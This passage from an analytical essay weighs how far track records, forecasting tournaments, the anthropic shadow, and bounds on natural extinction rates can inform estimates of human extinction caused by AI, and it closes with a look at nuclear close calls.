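| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people, extrapolated from incidents | 0.07% |
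| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He calls the exercise rough and offers the result as a starting point that people should adjust in light of other arguments.

The row for threatening inventions comes closest to the track-record argument, because none of those inventions wiped out humanity, yet its average is still nearly 4%. Freitas-Groff used a rule closely related to Laplace's and got answers from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how he counted. With no extinctions in the record, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, so 4% is not much cause for worry. It does show that putting AI among past false alarms isn't enough to make the risk negligible.

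Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low number. A person can get a low number from asteroids or a high one from the large animals that died out after humans arrived. An asteroid doesn't make plans or respond to attempts to stop it. The animals are the better comparison if future AI does both, but a bad one if it remains a tool that people switch on and off. Choosing between these classes requires a view about what AI will be like, which is what the outside view was meant to avoid.

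### The forecasting tournament

People with a good record of choosing reference classes might still do better than everyone else. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts, including AI specialists. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. They could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so on distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

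In the institute's 2023 report, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The report defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* described the superforecasters as "more optimistic about the future than AI experts." Participants argued for months, with money for persuading people, but the gap hardly narrowed.

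These estimates date from before the release of ChatGPT. Even then, superforecasters, the more sceptical group, thought extinction by AI very unlikely but didn't dismiss it. They put the chance at about 1 in 260, close to the half a per cent that Laplace's rule gives after 200 failed warnings.

In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

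Superforecasters' errors about AI progress don't imply that they were just as wrong about extinction. The chance of extinction by AI is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause it, multiplied by the chance that it then does so. Suppose a forecaster had put the first at 20% and the second at 1.9%, which gives 0.38%. This split is invented, since the published medians don't show how people reached them. If the forecaster then raises the first figure to 90% because of AI progress, the total rises to only 1.7%. Getting to one in five would require a much higher second figure, and a score on a mathematics test is little evidence about that figure.

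The two figures may not be independent, because fast progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, though better AI could also help with that research. If forecasters underestimated progress because they assumed AI would develop about as slowly as earlier technologies, they should check whether the same assumption made them less worried about the danger. Their errors about progress are a good reason to reconsider the 0.38% estimate, but they are not evidence for any particular replacement.

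### Whether to use a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster needs either a suitable reference class of past events or a well-tested theory to justify a probability. An insurer can price cover for car accidents because there have been millions of them. In their view, extinction by AI has no reference class because it would be unlike any past event, and no theory of AI is good enough to justify a probability instead. They conclude that forecasters are relying on personal judgement, and that nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events that have never happened.

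A risk can sometimes be assessed without a reference class. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, as The Economist recalls, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a bet on whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. There were no earlier nuclear tests to provide a base rate, but Hans Bethe had used physics to calculate that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superhuman AI, so the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about numerical estimates of AI risk, while also showing what kind of evidence would remove those doubts.

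The objection that no reference class is suitable for AI counts against Scott Alexander's estimate of one in five, but it counts equally against anyone who uses failed prophecies to put the risk near zero, because past false alarms are also a reference class.

Their case is weaker where it moves from unreliable numbers to policy. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible, because they hold that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. But an unknown risk may be high, so one could equally ask for policies that would be adequate if it were. An engineer who has no inspection records for a bridge can't say how likely it is to collapse, but that would not entitle the engineer to send lorries over it.

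## Whether survival hides the disasters that could have happened

The third premise of the track-record argument is that the surviving record is a fair guide to how often warnings of catastrophe come true. But nobody would have survived to report a correct warning of extinction, so every extinction forecast that people can look back on must have failed, even if the forecasters were very good.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a Cold Button Issues blog post, uses this point against Ryan Briggs, a sceptic who had made the track-record argument. It argues that we only find out a doomsday preacher was wrong when we survive, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." This conclusion is strange, but its error is not easy to explain.

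### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only cases that lasted long enough to be seen. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) gives the example of a man who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. He would have learned a good deal if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100.

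*AI risk and survivorship bias*, a LessWrong post, argues that LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen both commit survivorship bias. They point to technologies that people once feared and now use safely, but people would tend to stop using a technology that proved too dangerous, so it would be missing from the list. The criticism is fair, and adding leaded petrol and other failures to the list would address it. A list of extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

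### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) studied this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. For example, if an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. The lack of such a crater therefore seems to provide little evidence about how common these asteroids are.

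Their model has two numbers. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it if it does. People are around afterwards if there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there was one and they survived, which has probability *PQ*. Given that people are around, the probability of a catastrophe in their past is therefore

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

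Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 copies of Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive the eruption on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 Earths that still have people, only 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as the disaster gets deadlier, and for events that nobody could survive, they conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

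The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't yet follow that people on a surviving Earth should raise their estimate of the danger. A simpler example helps show why.

### Five crises

Suppose humanity has survived five crises. Either each of them had a 50% chance of killing everyone, or each had a 1% chance, and before the first crisis the two possibilities looked equally likely. If the crises were of the dangerous kind, the chance of surviving all five was 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they were of the mild kind, it was 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Ordinary updating gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of

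0.031 ÷ (0.031 + 0.951) ≈ 3%.

*We live in the luckiest timeline*, another online essay, argues that surviving existential risks gives us "basically zero insight" into them, because we could only be alive in worlds that survived. On this view, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis stays at 50%, and the chance of dying in a sixth crisis of the same kind is about 26%, compared with under 3% after ordinary updating.

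The disagreement is over the probability of surviving if the crises were dangerous, which ordinary updating sets at 3%. Keeping the dangerous hypothesis at 50% requires replacing both that 3% and the 95% with 100%, on the grounds that nobody could have observed anything but survival. But although only survivors can look back, it was still possible that nobody would survive.

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. Jonas Moss, a reader, at first defended the view that you have learned nothing about which gun you hold. Crisford asked what you should then do if you had to play a second round. If you had learned nothing, you might as well switch guns. But people who always switch must use the deadlier gun once, so only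 about one in 1,000 of them survives both rounds, compared with about half of those who keep their first gun. Whether you treat survival as evidence can therefore affect your chance of surviving the next round.

### Thomas's argument

Thomas argues that the shadow creates no bias even in the volcano model, where people can see some past eruptions. He reaches this conclusion by changing an ordinary case in small steps.

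Jacob flips a coin many times and uses the share of heads to estimate how the coin is weighted. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she never barks. Her silence would be evidence that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from it.

In the next case, volcanic eruptions on Earth replace heads, and eruptions that end all life on Earth replace barks. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where she is safe from the eruptions. She counts them and sees that none ended all life. Like Jacob, she should take the frequency at face value.

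Finally there is Jack, who lives on Earth. A fatal eruption would have prevented his existence but not Jill's, but they can know all the same facts about Earth's history. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and this is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so he should reach the same estimate of that rate as Jill.

To examine the factor of 5.5, suppose that Jack's planet has had one eruption in eleven periods, that life survived it, and that any eruption has a 90% chance of being fatal. Jack is comparing two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period.

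| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39.1% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets that survive, a record of one eruption in eleven periods is about four times as likely if eruptions are common as if they are rare. But planets with common eruptions hardly ever survive, so the first row favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Together the two rows favour it by about 72 to 1, exactly the same ratio as for one head in eleven flips of a coin with the same two possible chances of heads. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues overemphasised the effect in the middle row and neglected the one in the first.

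Even so, a long run without disaster does not prove safety. Laplace's rule still assigns some probability to an eruption on a planet with no recorded eruptions, whether or not an eruption would have killed the observer.

### Replies to Thomas

The step from Jacob to Jill is the most disputable. The number of people who ever live depends on whether an eruption kills everyone, but presumably not on Jacob's coin. Some philosophers think you should reason as if you were a random member of all the people who ever live. On that view, finding yourself fairly early in history is evidence that history will be short. This is called the doomsday argument. Thomas rejects this reasoning because it would make ordinary judgments about chances depend on how many people there will eventually be, though he expects others to disagree. Even if they are right, the doomsday argument is a separate reason for pessimism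 and does not depend on hidden disasters.

Crisford found one way to defend the anthropic shadow argument, but thought it too fragile to rely on. If there are enormous numbers of inhabited planets, some will last a long time however dangerous planets are, so we should expect somebody to reach our stage of history. If we also treat ourselves as a random draw from only the observers who live at that stage, our own survival is no evidence of how dangerous planets are. But there seems to be no good reason to leave out everyone who lived earlier, and it is hard to say which stage of an alien planet's history matches ours.

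Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors defend the anthropic shadow. They imagine a type of disaster that sterilises half of the surviving Earth-like planets every 100 million years. Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would then be about 1 in 35 trillion, yet its future life expectancy would still be around 100 million years. They argue that the shadow also points to a greater danger, which is that Earth may be fragile. If some kind of pressure has been building up, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. Their main candidate is runaway global warming.

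They accept that a person is more likely to be on a safe kind of planet than a dangerous one, but reply that all habitable planets may share some minimum level of danger. That could be true, but showing it would take evidence from geology or climate science, because survival alone favours a safer hypothesis whenever one is available.

### What the shadow cannot excuse

Thomas's argument seems stronger to me, but even if Thomas is wrong, the doomsayer gains little. Survival hides only disasters that would have left no observers. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, or computers had failed everywhere in January 2000, plenty of people would have survived to write about it. Failed forecasts of famine and computer breakdown therefore count fully as evidence, and so do most of the other cases on the sceptic's list.

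The shadow also gives no positive reason to expect AI to kill everyone, because throwing out the record leaves people with whatever they believed before they looked at it. In the five-crises example, the dangerous hypothesis stays at 50% because we assumed 50% at the start. Somebody who had started at one in a million would still be at one in a million.

If survival does count as evidence, it supports the sceptic's case only for dangers like those people have already survived. Humanity has a very long record of surviving natural disasters, so that record is a good test of how much such evidence can show.

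### How likely is natural extinction?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would have given humanity about one chance in a million of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it one chance in ten, so the true risk is probably below that as well. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

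They also checked whether selection could have misled them. A species may need a long time to develop science, so only lucky species would get that far. Suppose human species typically died out after 1,000 years, and science took a million years on average to appear by chance. The few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually early, and those scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than our 200,000. In this model, correcting for selection at most doubles the limits, however slowly science tends to develop.

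The correction matters much more if science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas argues that no correction is needed even if the period is fixed, because surviving that long is itself evidence that the risk was low. Other species offer an independent check. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have come only about once every 30 million years.

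Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, examined vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would spread at the speed of light, without warning, and destroy everything it reached. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9% confidence that cosmic disasters sterilise a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years.

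The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that a planet's formation date is generally no guide to such risks, because the method works only for disasters that also stop later planets from forming. Hostile robots colonising space, one of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would presumably target existing planets rather than wait aeons for new ones. Vacuum decay would stop later planets from forming, so the objection mainly narrows the result.

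We can learn very little about AI risk from these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict theirs to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that need new technology. Humans survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or AI, so that survival is not evidence about the danger of either. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. By his estimate, if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times the highest of the limits on natural risk.

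### Nuclear close calls

A new technology has no long record of survival, but it may have a record of near misses. Near misses leave witnesses, so people can study them without worrying about the anthropic shadow. A near miss can also show that a disaster is possible before one happens.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships surrounded a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear weapon. According to History Hit's *8 Nuclear Close Calls that Nearly Spelled Disaster*, one officer decided to fire it and a second agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the submarine fleet, overruled them. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning equipment reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

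Chatham House, a London think tank, concluded in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) that the world had been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant." He thought the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggested that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis, which would make the 1983 alarm much less frightening than it is reputed to be.

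One difficulty for the alarming view is that the risks add up. If each of Tertrais's 49 cases had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 0.6%. At 1% each, it would have been about 61%. *Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum post, notes that estimates that look reasonable for single incidents can be too high in total, and considers whether the anthropic shadow explains the mismatch. It probably explains little of it, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors, including historians who would know that the war had happened. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence that the typical incident was less dangerous than it looked.

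A peaceful record is not evidence that every incident was safe. Kennedy believed the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, and even at those odds peace was the more likely outcome. Judging such a case means deciding what would probably have happened if a different officer had been aboard the submarine, or if Petrov had trusted his equipment. Petrov's superiors might have noticed the mistake themselves, and whether they would have affects whether his decision looks like luck or like a working safeguard.
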